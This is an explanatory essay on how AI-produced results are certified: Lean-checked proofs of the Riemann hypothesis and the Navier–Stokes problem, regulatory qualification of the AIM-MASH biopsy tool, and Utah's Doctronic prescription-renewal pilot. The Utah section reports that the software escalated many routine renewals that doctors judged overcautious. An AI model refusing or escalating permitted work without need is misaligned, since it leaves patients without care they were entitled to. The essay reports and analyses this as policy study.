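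Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed DeepMind's score, but the IMO also stated that it could not validate the companies' methods. It did not know how much computing power they had used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results. The students worked in a supervised hall, but for the AI systems the coordinators certified only the proofs and relied on the companies' account of how they were produced.

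### What a machine-checked proof certifies

A third company, Harmonic, avoided the question of who would mark its 2025 olympiad solutions by writing them in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes both the theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic.

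In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use for oranges. The proof relied on very large computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, who reported after years of work that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all of the calculations. The journal published it anyway. Because the journal could not certify the proof, Hales led a team that completed a formal proof in 2014.

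The same problem returned on a far larger scale in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the written version runs to more than 250,000 pages and he has not released it.

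One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) The communities used four criteria from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena. The post appeared eight days before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could have chosen the criteria to suit this proof. The criteria are that the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, it proves that statement and no other, and the proof is valid.

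Most of this work is mechanical. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof file. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code is identical to the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib states it. Several proof checkers then accepted the raw file. The checks ran on plain data because Lean source code can contain instructions that run during compilation, which a dishonest author might use to tamper with the checker. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent kernel checked the whole proof in less than half an hour.

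Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose model found the proof. That would be worrying if the certificate depended on Claude's opinion, but it depends on the kernels, which are ordinary programs that other people also ran.

A kernel can contain bugs, and Xena mentions that Lean's had one that could have let a false proof through. The communities therefore used checkers written by different people in different programming languages. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in Hindustan Times, explains that two versions are unlikely to contain the same bug. They could still share a flaw in Lean's logic itself. Two of the checkers address this risk because each has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

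People still have to check the first criterion. A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant. For example, someone might write the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, in Lean as "for every N there are two different primes p and q above N with (p − q)² ≤ 4". In ordinary arithmetic, this is equivalent to the conjecture. But Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 whenever the true answer would be negative, so 11 − 101 is 0, and any two different primes satisfy the inequality if p is the smaller one. An AI system could prove this version in a few lines, and every kernel would rightly accept the proof.

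The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually safe case. Its statement in Mathlib takes a few lines, experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, and nobody trying to prove it had worded it to suit a proof. Even so, the statement needs a clause excluding the number 1, because Lean has to assign the zeta function some value there, while mathematicians leave it undefined. The clause is harmless, but few readers could tell that for themselves. The rest rely on Mathlib's maintainers, who have the same role here as the outside reading centre had in the trial of the retinal program.

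### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Xena, about 45% of them (roughly 325) came with some Lean code. Buzzard advises readers to run the tests on any AI-generated code before trusting it, but nobody had yet done this systematically for many of these papers. The phrase "checked in Lean" in a press release can therefore mean much less than it did for the Riemann hypothesis.

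The other 400 or so have no formal proof, and three of them have already been retracted because of a sign error. That is under 1%, but it includes only the errors found so far. To learn the true rate, referees who are already overloaded would have to check a random sample closely.

*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) favours a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but warns that a careless one would probably do lasting damage. The twin primes example shows part of the danger. If an AI adds a subtly wrong definition to a shared library, every later theorem that uses it inherits the mistake, and the kernels will not find it.

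### The conditions for a Millennium Prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of its Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. Before it will consider a proof, its rules (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2022) require publication in what it calls a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and then "general acceptance in the global mathematics community", which the institute judges at its sole discretion. It takes no direct submissions and does not have to explain its decisions. This process gives other mathematicians time to find a mistake before the institute consults its own experts.

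The Clay Mathematics Institute has awarded its prize for only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Several teams spent years writing out the argument in detail, and mathematicians accepted the proof because some of them had come to understand it. The institute then appointed a committee of mathematicians, including Andrew Wiles and Terence Tao, to consider whether the proof was correct. In 2010 it awarded Perelman the prize, which he declined.

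The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium Prize problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had taken 88 hours to find a case where the speed grows without limit, and that another model had then written and checked the proof in Lean in 17 hours. The company has said that it does not intend to claim the prize.

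The proof also raises the question of whether Clay's text states the problem experts had in mind, even if the Lean version matches that text exactly. Clay's official description allows four answers, two showing that flows stay smooth and two showing that they can break down. The last two allow an outside force to push the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses such a force. Scientific American concluded that the problem as written is solved, but many experts had imagined a problem without the force, and some may call the result a loophole. A proof checker cannot settle that disagreement. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming that flows can break down without any force, but they had not yet released a data file needed to check a key step.

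The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as having "apparently been settled" and the evaluation process as "deliberately unhurried". Europa Press's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) reported that the institute will not validate the solution for at least two years, so autumn 2028 at the earliest. It could take longer, because the two years run from publication in a qualifying outlet, and a paper on OpenAI's own website may not count. If OpenAI never submits the proof to a journal, somebody else may have to write it up before the two-year period begins.

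The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that the paper's author is OpenAI, although the paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together. This doesn't break the rule against AI authors, because a company can answer for a claim, but it leaves readers without a named mathematician who has vouched for the argument. Alpöge's case is simpler because he put his own name to the Riemann proof, but UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying the BBC, reports that Clay has not decided about him either. Clay's president, Martin Bridson, said the institute wrote its rules before modern AI.

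It may be harder to certify who deserves credit for a result than whether the result is true. Clay's rules let it recognise earlier work on which a solution crucially depends, and share the prize with those who did it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed without AI. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI's system had benefited from drafts that he and Alpöge kept in the company's coding tool. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work. It first wrote that it could not rule out an indirect effect through anonymised data used to improve its models, and later reported that an internal investigation had excluded any influence, a finding that nobody outside the company has certified. In 2025 the IMO coordinators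 could likewise grade a proof but not check how the company had obtained it.

### An AI reader in liver trials

Drug agencies can certify an instrument for use in many trials, although they have no equivalent of the kernel that checks a formal proof. In 2025 the European and American agencies did this for an AI tool that reads liver biopsies.

Metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), called NASH until 2023, is an inflammation of the liver caused by excess fat. In a typical trial, patients have a biopsy before and after treatment, and pathologists score the tissue for fat, inflammation, swollen cells and scarring. Pathologists often disagree on these scores. In *Suboptimal reliability of liver biopsy evaluation has implications for randomized clinical trials* (Davison et al., 2020), three pathologists scored the same biopsies, and their agreement on inflammation was about 0.33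 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Such disagreement can make a trial miss a drug that works. Suppose the disease clears up in 30% of patients on the drug and 15% on placebo. A reader who recognises 70% of the cleared livers, and wrongly reports clearance in 15% of the rest, would record clearance in about 32% of the drug group and 23% of the placebo group. The trial would need about 450 patients per group instead of about 120, by the sample-size formula used for comparing two tools.

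The American company PathAI made the tool, AIM-MASH (formerly AIM-NASH), which scores digital images of the tissue. PathAI trained it on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists on over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials. In March 2025 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued a qualification opinion saying it will accept trial evidence from the tool when one expert pathologist verifies each reading. The usual standard is a consensus of three pathologists. In December 2025 the tool became the first AI system that the FDA qualified under its programme for drug development tools. Any company can now use it in a MASH trial for the qualified purpose without justifying it again.

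The pathologist still reviews the slide, accepts or rejects the scores, and is responsible for the final reading. In the main validation, *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool for scoring of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis* (Pulaski and colleagues, 2025), pathologists who used the tool agreed better with an expert panel on inflammation and swollen cells than pathologists who worked without it. For fat and scarring, the study showed only that they did not do much worse. Improvement would matter most for scarring, the feature that best predicts liver failure and death, but the evidence of improvement is weakest there. PathAI's own staff took part in the study. The reference standard also came from pathologists, so the trial could not have shown the tool outperforming the best of them.

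The strongest argument for the tool is consistency. The EMA qualified a locked version, so the same image gets the same score in every trial, and a major change to the model may require a new qualification. Consistency also limits the harm from errors in a randomised trial, because if the tool makes the same kinds of mistake in both groups, it shrinks the difference between them but does not create one.

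That reassurance fails if the drug changes the tissue in a way that affects the tool. Suppose a useless drug removes some fat without clearing the disease, and the tool therefore reports false clearance in 25% of uncleared livers in the treated group, instead of 15%. With true clearance at 15% in both groups, the trial would record clearance in 32% of treated patients and 23% of controls, almost exactly the figures for the drug that worked. A pathologist might make the same error. Comparing the tool with independent readers in each new class of drug protects against this, as does checking later whether the treated patients had fewer liver failures.

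### The FDA's framework for AI evidence

Most AI that drug companies use will never go through qualification. In January 2025 the FDA published a draft guidance for these cases, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. Under it, a company first states the question it wants to answer and the model's *context of use*, meaning the role the model's output will play in answering it. The company then rates the risk, plans tests in proportion to it, runs them, reports the results and any departures from the plan, and judges whether the model is adequate for that role.

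The FDA judges risk by how much a decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of its examples, a drug has a life-threatening side effect, and a model alone determines which trial participants can go home without monitoring after a dose. Both factors are high, so the company would need strong evidence. In another, a model checks how full the vials are on a production line. A wrong volume could harm patients, but the company also measures a sample of vials independently, so the decision relies less on the model.

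The same reasoning applies to AIM-MASH. An error could put an ineffective drug on the market, and a pathologist's review reduces reliance on the model only if the pathologist sometimes overrules it. A company that cites human review to get a lower risk rating should show how often reviewers disagreed with the model and what happened when they did.

The framework does not cover drug discovery. If an AI system proposes a new molecule, the FDA doesn't need to know how, because the company has to test the molecule in patients whatever its origin. AI evidence needs special scrutiny when it replaces part of that testing. The FDA had not finalised the draft by January 2026, when it and the EMA jointly published ten principles for good AI practice in drug development. The principles also emphasise risk and a clear context of use, but they are too general for a company to work out how much evidence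 is enough.

### When the finding is wrong

| Institution | What it tests | Who signs | What follows an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical journal | Method and plausibility, through referees | Human authors | The authors investigate; the journal corrects or retracts |
| Lean and Mathlib communities | Whether the code proves the intended statement | The communities jointly | They withdraw the certificate, and others can rerun the checks |
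| Clay Mathematics Institute | Whether mathematicians accept the result after two years; its own experts may then consider the proof | The institute, without giving reasons | Ideally the wait exposes the error before any payment |
| FDA and EMA, for AIM-MASH | The tool's scores against expert pathologists, for one use | A pathologist for each biopsy; the drug company for the trial | The agency can withdraw its qualification and review drugs that relied on it |

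Mathematicians have by far the best way to check an AI's finding and the least liability if it is wrong. If the Riemann certificate proved wrong, many papers that assume the hypothesis would lose their support, but the Lean community would owe nobody compensation, and anyone with a large enough computer can check the certificate. Drug agencies are in the opposite position. If an AI's error led to the approval of an ineffective drug, patients would take it for years before anyone had counted enough liver failures to notice, and outsiders cannot recheck the evidence because the company holds the biopsies. An agency that qualifies an AI reader could narrow this gap cheaply by requiring companies to keep the slides, so that independent pathologists or a better tool can score them again.

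## Licensing an AI to practise and withdrawing human review in stages

Under the present qualification, a pathologist has to check every biopsy that AIM-MASH scores, however good the scores turn out to be. Hospitals, by contrast, reduce their supervision of trainee doctors in stages. A senior colleague approves a new doctor's orders before they take effect, later reads them afterwards, and eventually looks at only a few. Some regulators and academics want AI systems to earn independence in the same way. The certifier could then leave some questions open at launch, because it would learn from the system's work with real patients while a doctor was still there to stop mistakes. It would still have to decide how good the system's record must be before supervision is reduced, and it must be able to restore that supervision.

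### The Utah agreement

The first American programme of this kind for prescriptions started in Utah. On 6 January 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce announced that software from Doctronic would renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). Doctronic runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service with its own doctors.

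Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. In 2024 the legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can set a rule aside for one company for a limited time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all three parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, says that for 12 months the state's Division of Professional Licensing would take no action against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its software renewed a prescription. The division also promised not to discipline the company's doctors merely for being the named prescriber on such a renewal, if they had no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, and federal law still applies. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the licensing standards for the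 responsible doctors as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the promise not to discipline them.

The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already written it. It may not start a new drug, change a dose, or renew controlled substances or injections. The agreement lists about 190 permitted drugs, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptive pills and blood thinners.

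A patient proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software looks up her prescriptions in Surescripts, a national database of what pharmacies have dispensed, and asks her about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in her health. If everything fits the guidelines, it authorises the renewal, which costs $4 according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. If something doesn't fit, it passes the case to one of Doctronic's doctors. Doctronic must tell the pharmacist that the order came from an AI, and the patient or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor.

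### Three phases and a changing threshold

The signed agreement withdraws review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals itself and a doctor reviews every one afterwards. From then on, doctors review between 5% and 10% of renewals each month. (Doctronic's leaders seem to have described the second phase differently, since Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* has the company sampling 10% of cases at that point.)

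In January, Becker's Hospital Review, relaying Politico, reported that the first phase would end after doctors had reviewed the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The agreement as signed required 250 patients in total. With 190 drugs on the list, the software could have reached the second phase with little more than one reviewed patient per drug on average, and none for some drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later changed the criterion to match the press reports, so each group of drugs now advances separately after 250 prescriptions. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes. If those classes are the groups, doctors will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list reaches the second phase.

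The agreement lists things to measure, such as how often the software approves a request and how often doctors agree with it, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The office must approve the move to the second phase, so in practice it can decide what is good enough after it has seen the results. The investigators in the IDx-DR trial could not do that, because they had fixed their pass marks with the FDA before enrolling anyone.

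Utah has since been stricter. In the first stage of Nolla Health's acne pilot, two independent doctors must approve each prescription. Nolla can apply to advance only if doctors agree with the software at least 95% of the time and the software has never missed a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that should block the prescription. A serious adverse event immediately returns the system to full review.

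### The first five months

In May the state published results from Doctronic's first phase. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) gives the main figures. The software proposed a renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of these proposals. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software escalated the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who agreed that this was necessary in 69% of them and found it overcautious in 31%. If "overcautious" means that the doctor would have renewed, the figures make a complete table:

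| Share of all cases | Doctor would renew | Doctor would hold back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software proposed renewal | 65.5% | 6.5% | 72% |
| Software escalated | 8.7% | 19.3% | 28% |
| Total | 74.2% | 25.8% | 100% |

The software and the doctors agreed in about 85% of cases (65.5% + 19.3%). Much of this agreement was easy to reach, because most requests were straightforward. A program that renewed everything would have agreed with the doctors 74% of the time. Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance, is about 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

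The second column matters most for safety. Doctors wanted to hold back in about 26% of cases, and the software had proposed a renewal in a quarter of those.

This may underrate the software, because doctors also disagreed with one another. When the first doctor held back a proposed renewal, a second doctor reviewed the case and usually judged the renewal appropriate. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. But no second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had approved, so the procedure could raise the software's score but not lower it.

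Suppose a second doctor had read every proposed renewal and had also objected to 9%. The published figures imply that both doctors would have objected to about 3% of the renewals, only one to 12%, and neither to 85%. The software's success rate would then be 97% if one doctor's approval is enough and perhaps 85% if both must approve.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that officials prepared for the licensing board, reports that doctors agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. By the same arithmetic, two doctors in the example would agree on about 88% of the proposed renewals (the 85% that both approve and the 3% that both reject), while a single doctor agreed with the software on about 91%. The state's main claim is therefore plausible, at least for renewals.

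### What agreement leaves out

The doctors judged whether each renewal was appropriate from the information the software had collected. A woman on a blood thinner may have noticed black stools, a sign of internal bleeding. If the software doesn't ask about them and she doesn't mention them, the doctor reads an unremarkable history and approves the renewal. The case then appears in the table as an agreement, though the software and the doctor were both wrong. A doctor who had spoken to her might have asked about the symptom.

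The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and they assessed the software's recommendation instead of making their own decision first, both of which make agreement more likely. The state has started an independent evaluation, which will address the first problem if the evaluators choose the cases. It could address the second, and the missing question about black stools, by having an outside doctor interview a sample of the same patients without seeing what the software had asked or decided. These interviews would be easy to add in the first phase, when every patient is already waiting for a doctor's decision.

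The absence of harm so far is also weak evidence. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. But a doctor had approved every renewal, so the count would still be zero if the software had proposed ten dangerous renewals and the doctors had stopped them. Doctronic's risk ratings are more useful because they cover every disagreement between the software and the doctors. None was higher than "minor-to-moderate", although the company made the ratings itself. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the office judged that they posed little danger to ordinary users.

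By the 3/n rule, 250 cases without a serious error are compatible with an error rate of up to 1.2%. Under the original rule, which counted patients rather than renewals, this upper bound would have been higher. If 250 patients each made one request and the software proposed renewal for 72% of the requests, only 180 cases would have tested its approvals, and the bound would be 1.7%.

Serious errors in renewing common drugs are probably much rarer than that, which makes them hard to detect. If one renewal in 500 were dangerous, the software would still have a 61% chance of getting through 250 cases without one. The later phases would also be slow to catch such errors. Suppose Doctronic renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month in the third phase, two of them dangerous. A 10% sample would have about a 19% chance each month of including at least one of the two, so reviewers would take a little over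 five months on average to see their first. Sampling works well for common faults, such as an update that stops the software from asking about allergies. Patients and pharmacists will find most of the rare ones.

Unlike a trainee, an AI system can also be replaced by a different version after its supervisors have reviewed its work. Adam Oskowitz, a doctor and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, now that doctors have found many escalations overcautious. That could benefit patients, but it would also move some cases from the bottom row of the table to the top one, and the reviewed prescriptions would then come from an earlier version. The agreement allows for regular updates but has no rule for when an update sends the software back to the first phase. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal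 recommendations* (2026) quotes the state office as calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

### Renewing without the medical record

The best-grounded criticism of the pilot is that the software has limited patient data. Surescripts shows what a pharmacy dispensed, but not kidney function, blood pressure readings, a new diagnosis, or a specialist's recent decision to stop the drug. In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to patients' medical records.

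The officials found that ordinary care often does without past records. Pharmacists in most states, including Utah, may give an emergency refill on the dispensing record alone. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for people they have never met, and in many practices a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with little individual review. Requiring records would also shut out people who have no regular doctor, around 22% of Utah adults by one estimate, who may gain most from the service. But the officials conceded that the comparison is imperfect, because an emergency doctor can examine the patient and past records matter most in long-term illness.

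The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video consultation, and note the reason when they refuse both. It argued that compulsory access to records would add little safety because the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That argument is weak, because the same memorandum mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes that Doctronic have recent blood test results on file before renewing the diuretic chlorthalidone. For blood thinners, it proposes screening questions about bleeding before each renewal, laboratory values on file and regular visits to a doctor. These conditions would make the software much safer for these drugs, but less of a shortcut for patients who have no doctor.

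Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap. It now says its agreements forbid companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

### Who gets to decide

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the programme immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They wrote that they had learned of the pilot only after it had started, and that each renewal calls for a clinical reassessment, without which patients can stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

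The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that the board "serves in an advisory capacity". They also objected that the board had not agreed its letter in a public meeting. The state kept the power to change or cancel the pilot and invited the board to look at the data.

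Having doctors approve every renewal addresses the board's worry about patients in April, but not its worry about the later phases, since the purpose of the pilot is to remove that approval. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, summarised the state's position in his own words in a report carried by the Utah news site KSL: "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it." Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, sees the matter as one of jurisdiction. He said in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that lines between professions have to be legally defined, and that his department "draws and redraws those lines all the time".

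The board did not get the suspension it sought, but Boyd's office has since set up a working group with it, and the state removed two drugs from the list, the heart rhythm drug flecainide and the painkiller ingredient butalbital. The board apparently also has a role in the next agreement, with Nolla Health. The company met the board before it was approved, and HealthDay reports that a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews.

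The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, wrote to the board in June to support a cautious approach. It argued that agreement rates alone can't show that software is safe to use unsupervised, and that testing should also look for clinically important problems the software misses. A renewal request can give a doctor the chance to notice that a disease is getting worse, which software could miss even when it renews the prescription correctly. The college was also concerned about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and about who is liable when a patient is harmed. It urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair.

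Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that patients not taking their medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from obstacles to getting the prescription. Even if both figures are right, the number of deaths that easier renewals would prevent is unknown, and the state says it doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefit. The company's other main evidence is a study by its own scientists of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the software's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases. Nobody outside the company had reviewed the study, and it didn't test renewals. On its *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* page, Doctronic also advertises authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop", although the first phase does involve physicians.

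Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI, attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' economic fears. Doctors do have a financial interest, since renewals bring patients back to them. But the doctors behind the 91% figure work for a company that wants to automate renewals, so they have an interest in the opposite outcome. Reviewers whom neither side pays would settle more than a debate about motives.

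The FDA has mostly stayed out of it. In January it declined to comment and said the issue fell outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Doctronic regards its software as practising medicine, which states regulate, and its executives would not tell reporters whether they had approached the agency. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, thought the agency might defer to the states, as it has over medical marijuana, or might step in later. Doctronic's position looks weaker with each phase. While a doctor reviews every renewal, the company could at least try to argue that the software only advises a professional, which is one of the conditions for the exemption Congress created in 2016. It can no longer argue this once renewals go straight to the pharmacy.

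In July doctors were still reviewing every renewal, though KSL reported that Doctronic expected to move to automatic renewals soon. The agreement's 12 months ended in October 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says any continuation would be a new decision, and it has not recorded one in its public answers. It says it may grant up to two 12-month extensions, but the signed agreement mentions only one.

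### A licence for software

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) propose replacing improvised agreements like Utah's with something close to a medical licence. The FDA's device rules work best for a narrow tool from a single manufacturer. With a generative system, one company may build the underlying model, another adapt it and a third add to it, so no single company is clearly responsible. Licensing was part of the solution to a similar problem in late nineteenth-century medicine, when doctors' training varied enormously and quack remedies were common.

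Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes the parallels. The last column of the table below compares them with Doctronic's pilot.

| Element | Human doctor | Proposal for AI | Doctronic in Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | Accredited degree and national examinations | Technical tests of predefined skills | A company study of urgent care, none of renewals |
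| Supervised practice | Clinical training | A "residency" in accredited health systems | Review by the company's own doctors |
| Scope of practice | Approved services and patients | Approved functions, patients and degree of autonomy, with rules for supervision | Renewals of about 190 drugs |
| Local permission | A hospital grants privileges and can suspend them | A hospital's AI committee does the same and can switch the system off | None, since patients go directly to the company |
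| Continuing checks | Further education and periodic tests | Updated tests every year and reports on clinical performance | Monthly reports and a 5–10% sample |
| Discipline | A state board can fine, suspend or revoke | A digital board can impose probation, order changes, suspend or revoke, and publishes its actions | The state can end the agreement |

Eric Bressman's proposal differs from Utah's pilot most in the order of events. Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told reporters that the state should have demanded data on renewals before launch, and that it was mostly "accepting the company's word on good faith". Under his proposal, Doctronic would have had to pass tests on renewals first and then complete its supervised period somewhere that didn't profit from the result. Both requirements would clearly improve on the pilot, and Utah could adopt them without creating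 a licence.

The proposal also shifts liability to developers as the software gains autonomy. They would be liable for low-risk functions that the software performs alone, while the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for high-risk functions under supervision. This follows how hospitals treat trainees, but it leaves clinicians answerable for the hardest cases, where they may be least able to tell whether software that outperforms them is wrong.

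The analogy between software and a doctor has other weaknesses. An examination reveals less about a language model than about a person, for reasons already discussed with the FDA's proposal. A licence also assumes that its holder stays much the same from year to year, while a supplier can change the underlying model at any time, and an annual test could leave patients with a worse version for months. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warned of a similar problem in Utah, according to TechTarget. She said that once a system is in use, its maker may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it had at first, which she calls "scope creep". A licensing board could deal with this by licensing a specific version and defining in advance which changes need a new test, much as the FDA's change control plans do.

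A board might hesitate to suspend a system that renews prescriptions for half a state, even with good reason, because everyone who depends on it would be cut off on the same day. Suspending one doctor leaves a few thousand patients needing another. The hospital's power to withdraw a single function helps because it allows a smaller penalty. Nolla's automatic return to full review also helps, because it keeps the service running, but it only works if the company hasn't dismissed the doctors needed to do the reviewing. A certifier could require companies to keep enough doctors for this, though that would use up some of the savings.

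### The power to revoke

In Utah, the AI office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, after which the ordinary law on unlicensed practice applies again. Doctronic can also end it. The medical board can only advise, so the people who license the state's doctors could not suspend software that does part of a doctor's work.

Bressman and colleagues propose that a new federal digital licensing board would ideally hold that power. Failing that, the FDA would test AI systems before launch, so that companies didn't have to apply in 50 states. State medical boards would handle oversight and discipline, and a federal body would keep their standards consistent. In that second version, Utah's board could have acted on its own letter in April. It would also have been judging a competitor to its own profession, which is a reason to include members who aren't doctors and to publish the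 evidence behind each decision.

Physician-style licensing is one of four long-term models that Utah's officials want to examine. In their version, the FDA would evaluate a system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the Division of Professional Licensing, which refused the board's request, would keep the power to enforce the rules afterwards.

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill before Congress, would let AI systems prescribe drugs without a human's sign-off. It would change federal drug law so that an AI could count as a licensed practitioner if a state had authorised it to prescribe and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. Either could therefore stop the AI from prescribing by withdrawing permission. The bill would also make it much harder for the FDA to stay silent, because a system like Doctronic's could not qualify without a decision from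 the agency.

The Cicero Institute's model bill would instead have states license AI medical services. KSL reports that it is the template for many of the licensing bills introduced in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere. A state that issues such a licence could presumably revoke it, but a medical board, a commerce department and a new AI office would probably use that power quite differently. A company that lost its licence in one state could also carry on in another, unless the states shared their findings. Doctors who lose a licence are recorded in the National Practitioner Data Bank, a national register of disciplinary actions, and Bressman and colleagues want a public equivalent for AI systems.

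## What a professional's signature adds to an AI's answer

A doctor approved every renewal in the first phase of the Utah pilot, and a pathologist still signs each biopsy that AIM-MASH scores. Such a signature gives an injured patient somebody to blame. It also makes the answer more likely to be right if the signer corrects more wrong answers than they introduce, which depends partly on how often the software errs.

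### When review lowers the error rate

Suppose an AI gives a wrong answer with probability e. A reviewer looks at each answer before signing. She corrects a wrong answer with probability d, and changes a right answer to a wrong one with probability f. The error rate after review is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

where the first term counts the errors she missed and the second counts the errors she introduced. Review helps only if this sum is smaller than e, which simplifies to

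e × d > (1 − e) × f

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of an AI's errors but also changes some of its right answers to wrong ones. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, her review reduces errors overall only if she spoils fewer than about 2.6% of the right answers, or one in 38. If the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time, the limit is about 0.25%, or one in 400. A reviewer who spoils 1% of right answers would therefore lower the first error rate from 5% to about 3.5% but raise the second from 0.5% to about 1.2%.

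On yes-or-no questions, the left side of the inequality is the share of all cases in which the reviewer rightly overrides the AI, and the right side is the share in which she wrongly overrides it. Review therefore lowers the error rate exactly when more than half of her overrides are right. A hospital can check this without knowing e, because it only has to find out who was right when she and the AI disagreed.

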